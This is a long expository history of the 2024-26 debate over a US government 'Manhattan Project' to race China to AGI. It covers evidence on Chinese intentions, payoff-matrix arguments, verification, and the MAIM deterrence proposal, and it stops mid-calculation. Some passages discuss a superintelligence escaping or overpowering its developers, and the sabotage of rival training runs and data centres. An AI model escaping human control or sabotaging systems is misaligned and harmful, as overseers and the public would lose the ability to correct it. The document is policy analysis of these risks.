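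The Commission's chapter on AI, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), supports him. It describes a Chinese government that wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was investing heavily in chips and data centres. It lists the government's goals as economic growth, self-sufficiency and military uses such as autonomous vehicles and faster decision-making. The Commission judged that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited Alibaba's chairman, who thought Chinese companies were at least two years behind, and Baidu's chief executive, who complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them.

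About fifty Chinese companies were developing models in June 2024. A government rushing to build AGI would probably have concentrated its scarce chips in a few places. Ball quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel as saying that China could do this but had not yet tried. The chapter includes one precedent for a Chinese crash program, Project 596, which produced an atomic bomb in 1964. That is evidence that China can organise such an effort, but it doesn't show that China was organising one for AGI.

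Lovely also cited the 2017 AI plan from China's State Council, which set a target of a one-trillion-yuan industry by 2030, or about $190 billion in today's dollars by his estimate. One market forecast already expected China's industry to reach $155 billion by then, so the target looked to him like ordinary industrial growth rather than the upheaval that AGI might cause. He also pointed to a July 2024 Communist Party document that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, considered the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Lovely warned, however, that governments have reasons to exaggerate how cooperative they are.

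Seth Herd, who had commented on *Against Aschenbrenner* that summer, called Lovely's article really important but badly flawed. Herd also doubted that China was racing yet. But he thought a public statement from 2017 was almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believed in late 2024, since nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI in between. He thought any secret Chinese policy of racing to AGI was probably recent. He also complained that Lovely criticised the Commission for offering no evidence but offered very little himself.

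Lovely replied that he had cited more recent sources as well. He said he planned to study China's intentions in more depth but had not wanted to wait while a dangerous and unsupported story spread. He also argued that the Commission's failure to find evidence was "pretty convincing evidence in itself".

That depends on how hard the Commission had looked and on what it could publish. Its members received classified briefings, and it can put findings in a classified annex, so it could have had evidence that Lovely would never see. But the burden of proof was on Helberg, who had made the claim in public and offered nothing to support it.

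The pseudonymous writer Gwern added some evidence in a LessWrong comment, which Lovely then attached to his article. Gwern summarised a podcast by Steve Hsu, who had recently met Chinese officials, investors and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai. According to Gwern, Hsu had found no interest in an AI arms race. Chinese leaders were more concerned about chips, Taiwan and the country's ageing population, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on training one model without enthusiastic approval from the top. The people Hsu met were quietly confident that China could copy any important breakthrough a few years later and make more money from it. This is one traveller's impression, reported second-hand, but it still has some value as evidence because Hsu had spent years predicting that China would overtake the West, so he had no obvious reason to play down its ambitions.

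The Commission's own staff later published similar evidence. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, described a Chinese strategy of spreading AI through factories, public services and research, with little emphasis on a single breakthrough. She also noted that English speakers often translate the Chinese term for "general AI" as "artificial general intelligence", but in Chinese policy documents it means broadly capable AI, which need not match human intelligence. An American reading a translated plan could easily conclude that China was racing to build AGI.

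The spending figures Luong collected are also hard to reconcile with a Chinese crash program. Four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate put total Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. The American model trained with the most computing power that year used about 33 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Luong left open whether China preferred its strategy or had adopted it because American export controls kept it short of chips. If the shortage was the reason, China might still race once it had enough chips.

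### The missile gap

Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap", the false belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Politicians and defense officials promoted the idea, which helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. The Soviet Union actually had four long-range missiles, as in Ellsberg's story. Lovely noticed that OpenAI's new chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had warned of a "compute gap" a week before the report came out.

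The missile gap comparison fits in that officials asked the public to accept a frightening claim about a rival without showing evidence for it. But those who warned of a missile gap thought the United States was behind, and an accurate count of Soviet missiles could prove them wrong. The Commission thought the United States was ahead and wanted to race anyway. A count of Chinese chips would not change the mind of someone like Aschenbrenner, who argued that China would start racing once its leaders understood what AGI could do.

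Lovely and Herd both worried that the recommendation could cause the race it assumed. Herd believed that China was probably deciding whether to race around then, and that its decision would depend largely on how hostile American intentions appeared. He thought anyone who called for a race should promise at once to share the benefits with the whole world. China Daily (2024) reported the "Manhattan Project-like" proposal on November 28 in an article about the Commission's tougher line on trade. The article's headline material presented the Commission's report as a sign that Washington was weak and on the defensive. This confirms that Beijing would have known about the proposal within days, but not that anyone there was alarmed.

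Gwern asked what the United States would do if it built AGI a year before China. Chinese leaders would then know that AGI was possible, have a good idea of how to build it, and probably declare a national emergency to catch up. The United States could try to stop them with cyberattacks or air strikes, sell them the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth before its advantage ended. Gwern thought that people who wanted to race had no idea which of these they would choose, and that asking the AGI for a plan would not solve the problem, because the government would still have to be willing to carry it out. Larks (2024) reposted the comment to the Effective Altruism Forum as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*.

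Aschenbrenner proposed that the US use its lead to dictate an agreement, but his plan depends on an intelligence explosion. If AGI instead brought fast but manageable progress, a US government unwilling to attack China would probably let it catch up.

### Errors, and a suspected trial balloon

Lovely also found basic mistakes in the report. The Commission wrote about "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a closed model when it is a company. It said that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", which Lovely took to be a garbled version of a definition by the consulting firm McKinsey. Herd thought listing such errors was pointless or even harmful, because a person can misunderstand the details of AI and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. Lovely answered that someone who knew what ChatGPT was should have read a draft before the Commission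 called for a militarised race.

Herd is right that these mistakes have no bearing on whether China was racing. But Lovely found another mistake, in the definition of AGI, that directly affects the proposal. The definition covers systems "as good as or better than" humans but also requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds, so a machine as good as a typical person would meet the first condition and fail the second. Congress would have been funding a program without knowing whether its goal was a capable artificial worker or something close to superintelligence, which would be far harder to control.

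Ball suspected that one or more of the report's authors had inserted the recommendation as a trial balloon, to make the idea respectable and see how people reacted. He could not find "AGI" or "Manhattan Project" anywhere else in the report, despite its detailed section on AI. He also found the style out of place, citing a reference to AI that would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. The Commission's published text has "surpass", so this part of his evidence is weak. The missing explanation is better evidence, though it could equally be a sign of haste. At least one other commissioner took the idea seriously. Michael Kuiken explained to Axios in 2025 how it might work.

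Ball's main complaint was that the Commission had skipped every difficult question. He asked why it expected large general-purpose models to bring a decisive military advantage, when the military uses it described, such as autonomous drones and better targeting, would probably not depend on them. He pointed out that armies cannot function without electricity or computers, but nobody would organise a Manhattan Project for electricity. He thought AGI might similarly support weapons and supply chains without being a weapon itself.

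Ball also questioned whether AGI would need the giant data centres that made a government project seem natural. "Scaling laws" are the observed pattern that models get better at predicting text as developers increase data, computing power and model size. Ball noted that each small improvement takes far more resources than the last. He expected bigger models to do difficult tasks more reliably, which might matter a great deal for AI agents, but he doubted that better prediction alone would produce flashes of genius. OpenAI's o1 model had recently improved by using more computing power to answer each question, and Ball thought this needed data centres in different places. He did not trust the Defense Department to choose the right mix of data centres.

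Luong's figures show that companies went on to build very large data centres without a Manhattan Project. This answers Ball's doubt about whether such spending was realistic, but it gives more reason to ask, as he did, what the government would add.

Ball was also unsure that the United States would win a race run by governments. Patel had estimated that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months, perhaps near the Three Gorges Dam, while the United States had none ready. If China's main strength is state command, an American crash program could shift the contest in China's favour.

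Ball's remaining questions were practical. He asked whether the government would merge the leading labs and, if so, who would choose between their technical approaches. He also asked whether the labs' many foreign employees could stay, and whether the military would let the public use AGI at all. He noted that the same government was investigating Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia for possible antitrust violations and trying to break up Google, the largest owner of AI computing power. These objections do not depend on fear of losing control of AI, so they could persuade people the safety thinkers had never reached.

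### A race without a safety plan

People who did fear losing control of AI noticed that the Commission had left out AI safety. One LessWrong commenter searched the recommendations for "safety", "alignment" and "evaluation" and found nothing about AI. The words came up in other contexts, where the Commission wanted Congress to investigate safety certificates for imported consumer products, align investment restrictions with export controls, and evaluate Hong Kong's role in evading sanctions. The same commenter found it glaring that the Commission had chosen the Manhattan Project over Apollo as its model, and Lovely quoted someone on X who had made a similar remark.

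Aschenbrenner and Amodei had at least given safety as one reason for wanting a lead. The Commission treated the lead as the whole purpose, and its proposal would not have required the program to slow down if its systems appeared dangerous.

On November 16, before the report came out, Euronews (2024) quoted Max Tegmark as saying that the geopolitical contest to build AGI was "just a suicide race" and that nobody would care about nationality if humanity went extinct. He thought the real arms race was between American companies and that only national safety standards could stop it.

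On November 20, Tegmark (2024) responded directly to the Commission in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, published by the Future of Life Institute, and called the proposal a growing threat to national security. He reasoned that a system better than humans at all thinking would by definition be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. He argued that a race would leave developers no time to learn how to control such a system and would give them a strong incentive to hand decisions over to it. The AI might then end up running the financial and nuclear systems the country depends on. He again recommended building tool AI instead.

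The first step follows from the Commission's definition, because an AI that surpasses the best humans at every task must surpass them at AI research. How fast the AI would then improve does not follow from the definition, because it would still need computing power for its experiments.

Tegmark also accused the Commission of "scientific fraud", saying it had suggested that AGI was almost certainly controllable. The recommendation did not discuss control at all, and a reader could as easily conclude that the Commission had never considered the problem. Tegmark also suggested that the Commission had consulted few AI experts.

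Supporters of the recommendation were harder to find in these discussions. One commenter on the LessWrong thread agreed that, AI risk aside, the US government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognised that AGI was possible. They expected AGI to bring huge economic growth and perhaps a decisive advantage over adversaries. But they also doubted Helberg's claim about China, which they thought was convenient for a commission with a hawkish reputation. Their agreement also set aside AI risk, which was the subject of most of the argument among safety thinkers.

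On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers discussed why people who took the risk seriously might still support a race. One argued that a race would be a bad idea even if there was only a 5% chance that alignment was hard. Another replied that supporters probably considered a superintelligence loyal to the Chinese government about as bad as one that nobody controlled. If they also thought China had a greater than 5% chance of building such a system, they would accept the risk. Someone responded that this position was unreasonable, since China's values presumably include people existing and having mostly good lives.

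### Self-blame on the Effective Altruism Forum

The recommendation upset many effective altruists because they thought their movement might have helped bring it about. Larks posted the news on the day of the report as *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024). A commenter named sapphire wrote, "I spent all day crying about this", and called an arms race about the least safe way to build AGI. Sapphire blamed the community for being careless and self-aggrandising. Many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay, and the work behind it had started before he was involved.

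Michael Dickens was also sad about the report but did not feel that he had contributed to it or see what he should have done to prevent it. Another commenter asked whether the community had made Aschenbrenner write as he did about beating China, when most effective altruists seemed to oppose conflict between great powers. Oliver Habryka answered that a significant part of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the community. He doubted that the essay would exist without the community or without Holden Karnofsky's mentorship.

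A reply to Habryka accepted this but rejected the idea of collective guilt. The commenter argued that nuclear weapons would not have been developed without the physicists of the 1930s either, and that it was unclear whether better ethical norms among them would have prevented the bomb. The commenter added that Aschenbrenner's mentors had presumably not hoped he would make an arms race more likely.

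A harsher critic said the whole AI safety movement had told people for years that superintelligence was close and would be immensely powerful, so it should not have been surprised when some of them ignored the warnings and decided to build it first. Someone replied by asking whether the critic wanted people to lie. This person said many safety advocates had in fact kept quiet about how powerful AI might become, and that their silence had probably not helped because anyone could see AI improving. Levin and Maas had worried about information hazards in 2020, but by now governments had heard the warning and people were debating whom to blame for it.

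It is less clear that Aschenbrenner had much influence on the Commission, though commenters mostly assumed that he did. One guessed that Ivanka Trump's endorsement of his essay might matter more than the Commission's report, because her father valued personal loyalty so highly. American officials had treated AI as a contest with China long before 2024. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned in 2021 that China's plans and progress should worry all Americans. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with AI companies and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

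That history does not entirely clear the movement. Jason Matheny, who had worked at an Oxford institute devoted to existential risk, sat on the Schmidt commission and later ran RAND. Habryka had heard rumours that many people in effective altruist policy circles were hawkish and broadly agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. He thought there was only a 50% chance this was true, and he asked the leaders concerned to state their views. He guessed that people adopted these opinions after moving to Washington, where seeming friendly to China put them at a disadvantage.

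Someone who remembered those years differently pointed to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that Matheny had led. Its early work showed that China's AI was less advanced than many in Washington believed, and effective altruists had supported that work partly because they thought exaggerated fears would encourage an arms race. Another reader checked the Commission's witnesses for links to effective altruism and found only two testimonies, both from CSET. On a quick reading, neither clearly argued for or against a race. Ngor Luong, one of CSET's witnesses that year, later wrote the Commission's paper on China's different approach to AI.

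### Whether export controls had already started the race

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and many people working on AI policy supported the restrictions. Karthik Tadepalli argued in the thread that these controls were enough by themselves to start an arms race. He saw them as a declaration of hostility, and he thought that forcing the two economies apart left each country with less to lose from an arms race and more to gain. He concluded that anyone who backed the controls must find an arms race acceptable, because it was hard to justify them without believing that one was coming.

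Habryka would not go that far, but he had thought at the time that the controls would probably make a race worse. When effective altruists celebrated them as a great policy success, he became more inclined to think that their future work on AI policy would do more harm than good, although the collapse of FTX had affected him more.

The person who had defended CSET thought the controls were harder to judge than CSET's other work. Habryka considered them a central example of hawkishness towards China and wrote that their main motivation was to beat China in developing AI. The defender replied that some supporters had liked the controls partly because they held China back without directly helping American companies reach AGI sooner.

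Tadepalli's conclusion is too strong. A person can want China to have fewer chips because that would give the United States time to be careful. The argument works even better for someone who wants a pause, since a rival with few chips could not take much advantage of one. But the Commission's report partly supports his prediction about how China would react. According to the USCC chapter, the controls have made it harder for China to obtain advanced chips and have also spurred the Chinese chip industry to develop faster and spend more. The extra time helps safety only if the United States uses it to slow down, and the Commission recommended stricter enforcement of the controls in the same list in which it asked Congress to race.

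## Winter 2024–25: the paper arguing that the race defeats itself

In December 2024, a month after the Commission asked Congress to race for AGI, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Katzke worked at Convergence Analysis, an AI research group. Futerman, at Oxford, appears to be the GideonF who wrote *Against Aschenbrenner*. Stephen Clare had replied to that essay that governments would race because of what they stood to gain, whatever story anyone told them. *The Manhattan Trap* addresses this objection by asking what a selfish, well-informed government would want.

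### What the case for racing assumes

Katzke and Futerman thought the case for racing needs two assumptions, which they granted without defending. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. A government that expected only a modest military benefit could accept coming second, and one that had never heard of superintelligence would have no reason to hurry.

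The military assumption requires the advantage to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or see where it was leading and stop it. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at anyone's mercy. This is why Katzke and Futerman wrote about superintelligence rather than AGI. AGI might most benefit the country that spread it through its economy fastest, even if another country had invented it.

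Someone like Aschenbrenner, who held both assumptions, cannot easily dismiss an argument built on them. But the argument is less likely to persuade an official who wants AGI for economic growth. A reader on LessWrong suspected that some policymakers had in mind cheap labour and a much larger economy, and that losing control of such a system would not necessarily threaten the country's existence. Another reader replied that rivals would still mind becoming so much poorer than the winner.

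### Dangers for the country in front

If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project close to success as the end of its independence. Nuclear weapons protect a country only if enough of them would survive a first strike. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive one, so that neither side would be tempted to attack first. A superintelligence able to disable those weapons would remove the protection, so China would have to act before the Americans finished building it.

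Katzke and Futerman expected such an attack to be limited. China might use cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping the United States would not respond with full nuclear retaliation. They cited a war game about AI races in which countries that fell behind regularly started fighting, though players in a game do not risk their own cities. Aschenbrenner had mentioned the incentive to attack in a note, but Katzke and Futerman made it central to their argument.

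They considered three ways an American project might escape attack:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race.
- The United States might hide its progress, but its energy use, construction and researchers' movements would probably give it away.
- China might hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

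Good security would not solve the problem either. It would stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and shrinking the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

The paper's answer about an unaware China is too hasty. Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders to understand AGI soon, so an American official might want a head start before they did. But the head start would last only until the project attracted attention, and the Commission had made its proposal public.

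Katzke and Futerman argued that the military assumption increases the danger of losing control of a superintelligence, however likely that loss is to begin with. They did not estimate the likelihood themselves. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the country that built it. It would need to be far ahead of everyone else's AI, which suggests that it had improved very quickly, perhaps by automating AI research. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems might then fail before anyone could develop new ones. A race would also put pressure on developers to cut corners on safety.

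This reasoning shows only that the risk is higher than it would be if progress were slow, although the paper sums up the point by saying that the risk is high. An optimist who put the risk at one in a thousand could multiply it by ten and still want to race. One reader objected that the authors should have taken a position, because officials needed to hear from experts that losing control was a real and perhaps very likely danger.

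Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of the superintelligence, the few people in charge of it would be as far ahead of Congress, the courts and the army as the country was ahead of China. Katzke and Futerman preferred a world led by a democratic United States to one led by China or Russia, but they doubted that American democracy would survive winning the race. A reader questioned whether this would bother the American officials then in power.

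The three dangers come one after another, so a country's chance of getting past all of them is the product of its chances of getting past each. For example, a country with a 70% chance each time would have only about a 34% chance overall.

### The payoffs of racing and holding back

Levin and Maas had described a race for AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman thought it was a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, where each side's first choice is for both to hold back, and each races only if it doubts that the other will. The difference depends on how a government ranks the possible results. In the illustrative trust dilemma below, the numbers show how good each result is for the United States. China faces the same choices with the roles reversed.

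| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

The United States should hold back if China is certain to hold back, because 4 is more than 3, and race if China is certain to race, because 1 is more than 0. If China holds back with probability p, then for the United States holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 50%.

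Now suppose that the American government values winning alone at 5.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 5 | 1 |

Racing is now worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always 1 more than holding back. The US would therefore race however much it trusted China, even though both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

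In their own example, Katzke and Futerman assigned payoffs of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to both countries racing, and 0 to being left behind. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They concluded that the worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less trust the two sides need to hold back.

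The race is a trust dilemma only if each country values mutual restraint more than winning alone. A government could consider mutual restraint a hundred times better than a race and still race if it considered winning alone slightly better than restraint. A LessWrong reader raised this objection, and thought that mutual restraint might be best for both countries' citizens while a state acting for itself would still prefer to win. Another reader feared that commercial pressure within each country would turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

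The paper replies that winning alone is dangerous too, since a rival that is not racing can still attack and a superintelligence can still escape control. But some of the danger comes from haste, and a country racing alone would have less need to hurry. People who think alignment is hard, as MIRI does, will rank winning alone far below mutual restraint, because they think even a careful developer would probably fail. But anyone who thinks alignment is fairly easy may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma again.

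### Whether the two countries could check on each other

Katzke and Futerman gave an example of how fear of a rival can lead a government to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. An agreement would change its decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

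To do this, the paper relies on verification, which lets each country check that the other is keeping an agreement. Promises cannot do it, because no realistic penalty for breaking one matters much when a country's survival is at stake. Verification doesn't change the payoffs, but each country knows that if it is caught cheating, its rival will start racing too.

Inspections can also give away military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this a trade-off between transparency and security, and consider it the main reason arms control is rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later found that a treaty has the best chance when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy and armed forces.

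Ordinary AI fails both tests, so Katzke and Futerman did not expect arms control for AI in general to succeed. They thought superintelligence would pass both. A project to build it would need enormous data centres full of identifiable chips, and no economy yet depends on superintelligence. If a country kept those data centres separate from the ones running its military AI, inspectors would learn little about anything beyond the project. Satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could each catch some violations that the others missed.

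They thought an agreement could work even with far from perfect verification, because both sides would want it to last. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, suggested starting with talks between American and Chinese officials and technical experts, which might lead to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also suggested that Donald Trump's unusual approach to foreign policy might suit the task. The original paper went further, saying that two governments that recognised each other as rational might need little verification. But it also said that racing is rational for a government that expects its rival to race, so knowing that a rival is rational is not enough to predict whether it will race.

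Several readers doubted that a superintelligence project would be easy to spot. One recalled Dylan Patel's suggestion that China could put its chips in an existing factory and run them on electricity already supplied for making steel. The same reader pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained strong models with limited hardware, and guessed that a few hundred brilliant people and a few thousand chips might be enough. DeepSeek's models are stronger evidence that a follower can catch up cheaply than that anyone could build superintelligence with so few resources. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that verification would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

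A more damaging objection is that no clear line separates useful AI from superintelligence. One reader expected AI to get gradually better at many jobs, including AI research, so that ordinary products would lead step by step to the dangerous system. Another noted that AI developers sell their intermediate results, which the Manhattan Project did not do. A defender of the paper could reply that gradual progress would give nobody a decisive advantage, and so no reason to race. But gradual progress could still end in a sudden jump once AI took over the research, and that jump could happen in a data centre that had served customers for years. Inspectors would therefore need to check how the chips were being used as well as count them.

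Another reader thought the United States and China were already racing deniably, through chip export controls, military contracts and ventures such as Stargate, and noted that no war had started. Stargate is a private American data-centre project that Trump endorsed in January 2025. According to AI Frontiers, its investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The paper predicted an attack only when a rival believed that superintelligence was near, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence against its argument. But it suggests that a build-up by companies may alarm other countries less than a declared government project.

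### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 three better-known authors also rejected a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that it would provoke the hostility it was supposed to protect the country from. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplied training data to AI companies. Critics could not easily accuse Eric Schmidt of ignoring China, because he had chaired the national commission that warned about Chinese AI in 2021.

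They imagined the government sending chips and top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals, to a desert compound that satellites could see and missiles could reach. They argued that China would not wait quietly for the United States either to dictate terms or to lose control of its AI. Their diagram of possible outcomes includes one in which an American project outpaces China and keeps control of automated AI research, but still fails to produce a superintelligence. Even then, Beijing might treat the attempt as a serious escalation.

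The Commission had asked for contracts with AI companies and had not mentioned a desert compound. A programme spread across existing data centres would be harder to destroy in one attack, but harder for China to distinguish from ordinary business. The political part of the objection applies to either design, because it depends on China knowing that the US aims to dominate it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also worried that officials in a race would accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat. They contrasted this with Arthur Compton, who was willing to accept only about a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

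Like Katzke and Futerman, they expected rivals to attack a project that was about to succeed, but they thought this threat could keep the peace. They called this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each country would know that others could sabotage its project before it gained a monopoly on superintelligence. Spies might first tamper with a training run so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, hackers could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, with missiles as a last resort. Moving the largest data centres underground would offer limited protection and could make construction take three to five times as long.

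The two papers differ most on trust. Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities it would forbid, and because nobody had a way to verify compliance. They still wanted inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. In their plan, the threat of sabotage gives a country leverage to demand them. Katzke and Futerman hoped fear of the race would be enough to bring both sides to an agreement.

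Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, called the plan "highly not crazy" if its assumptions were true. One assumption is that every important government believes its rivals would really attack. A government that doubted this might press ahead and start the conflict that deterrence was meant to prevent.

### The remaining case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (July 2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, gives the most careful statement of the case for racing in this exchange before trying to refute it. Besides the fear of a rival's dominance, it presents the argument that faster AI development also speeds up alignment research. On this view, researchers need powerful models to study, since results from weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful models can do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing down would delay both the dangerous systems and the means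 of controlling them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum replied that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They added that tests revealing a dangerous model are of little use if the developer can't stop without losing the race. Even if alignment succeeded, political dangers would remain, such as a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI first. A supporter of racing could answer, as Aschenbrenner did, that a country with a long lead can stop without falling behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that anyone could keep such a lead, because competitors could steal the model or sabotage the data centre.

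They summarised their argument by changing the payoffs in steps:

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is riskier than its supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has large benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum asked readers to look at the order of the numbers, not their size, and the order shows how much depends on the last step. They thought racing was no longer the dominant choice after the third step, but at that point a country still does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Only the last step, an increase from 3 to 5, makes restraint the better choice against a rival that holds back, and it assumes cooperation would work well. A reader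 who doubts that assumption can accept everything they say about the dangers of a race and still want to join one.

They were less sure about sabotage. They thought it might buy time, but they expected better algorithms and chips to eventually let countries build dangerous AI without huge data centres that others could find. If defences against hackers improved, missiles would be the only threat left.

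Some scholars have argued that developing AGI faster could make the world safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps subtitled her 2025 essay in a RAND collection "how accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote with Matthew Rendall in 2026, cites her among those who suggest that AGI could help monitor arms agreements and reduce misjudgements in a crisis. The paper itself argues that a race would make misjudgements more likely, because nobody can count AI abilities as they count missiles, and so each side could go to war believing it would win. It also cites James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, the military assumption behind *The Manhattan Trap* is false, but frightened governments might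 still strike first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) used a mathematical model to study how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Dung co-wrote it, so the later papers are not wholly independent of his earlier work.

The remaining case for racing rests mostly on pessimism about China. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, if China's choice doesn't depend on America's, holding back is better only when the chance that China will also hold back is above one in three. They declined to say what a country should do if its rival was certain to race. They considered such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If there is a 20% chance that China holds back while the United States races, racing is worth 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4. Holding back is worth 5 times the chance that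 China does the same, so American restraint would have to raise that chance from 20% to more than 28% to be the better choice.

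## 2025: arguments over how a government project should be built

*The Manhattan Trap* and the papers that followed it left open what the US government should do if it entered the race anyway. Some safety thinkers expected the government to become involved in AGI regardless of advice, and asked what kind of involvement would be least dangerous. A central question was whether the government should merge the leading companies into one project, as Aschenbrenner expected, or supervise several competing companies.

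### One project or several

In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared the two in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which they called a rough research note. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published it.

A merger would end the commercial race that worried Aschenbrenner, but Hadshar and Davidson expected this benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside a single project can race each other too, and the government could regulate companies without merging them. Competition can also make AI safer, because companies have reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

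The effect on the race with China was harder to predict. Pooling the companies' chips would speed up American development, and a longer lead would give the United States more time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own companies, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold the Americans back by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel much of the speedup. Politicians who had created a project to beat China would also find it harder to pause, even with a longer lead. GideonF had made a similar argument that summer.

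A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security. It would also be a more tempting target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a merger would protect model weights more against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

They thought the overall effect of a merger was very unclear, and told readers who were very confident it would be good, "you shouldn't be". Their best guess was that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. That guess depended partly on their view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI was below 10%, which they noted was lower than many people's estimates.

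One reader objected that each additional project is another chance to build a misaligned AI, which matters more to someone with a higher estimate of that risk. If each of four projects had an independent 10% chance of building one, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In practice the projects would use similar methods and tend to fail or succeed together, so the difference between one project and four would be smaller. Another reader thought Hadshar and Davidson had missed the most important effect of a merger, which was that it would slow AI development a great deal. Anyone who wants more time for alignment research would count that as a reason to merge.

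### How large a project could be

Epoch AI's figures suggest that a well-funded merger would do the opposite. In July 2025, Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* estimated how much computing power the United States could put into one training run by the end of 2027. It assumed political support and ample money, and did not predict or recommend such a project.

They began with the share of the economy that earlier projects took. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP came to about $122 billion a year in 2025 terms. NASA took about 0.8% at the height of Apollo, or $244 billion. (Levin and Maas had put Apollo at 0.4%.) Berg and Ho used the larger sum for three years and turned it into computing power as follows:

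- About 80% of the money buys hardware, which is $195 billion a year.
- Each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. Three years of purchases are therefore worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times the first year's, or about $779 billion of hardware at the starting price.
- Nvidia's H100 chip performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar it costs, so all this hardware could in theory perform 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
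- A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. The chips reach only about 40% of their theoretical speed, but using less precise numbers doubles what they can do.

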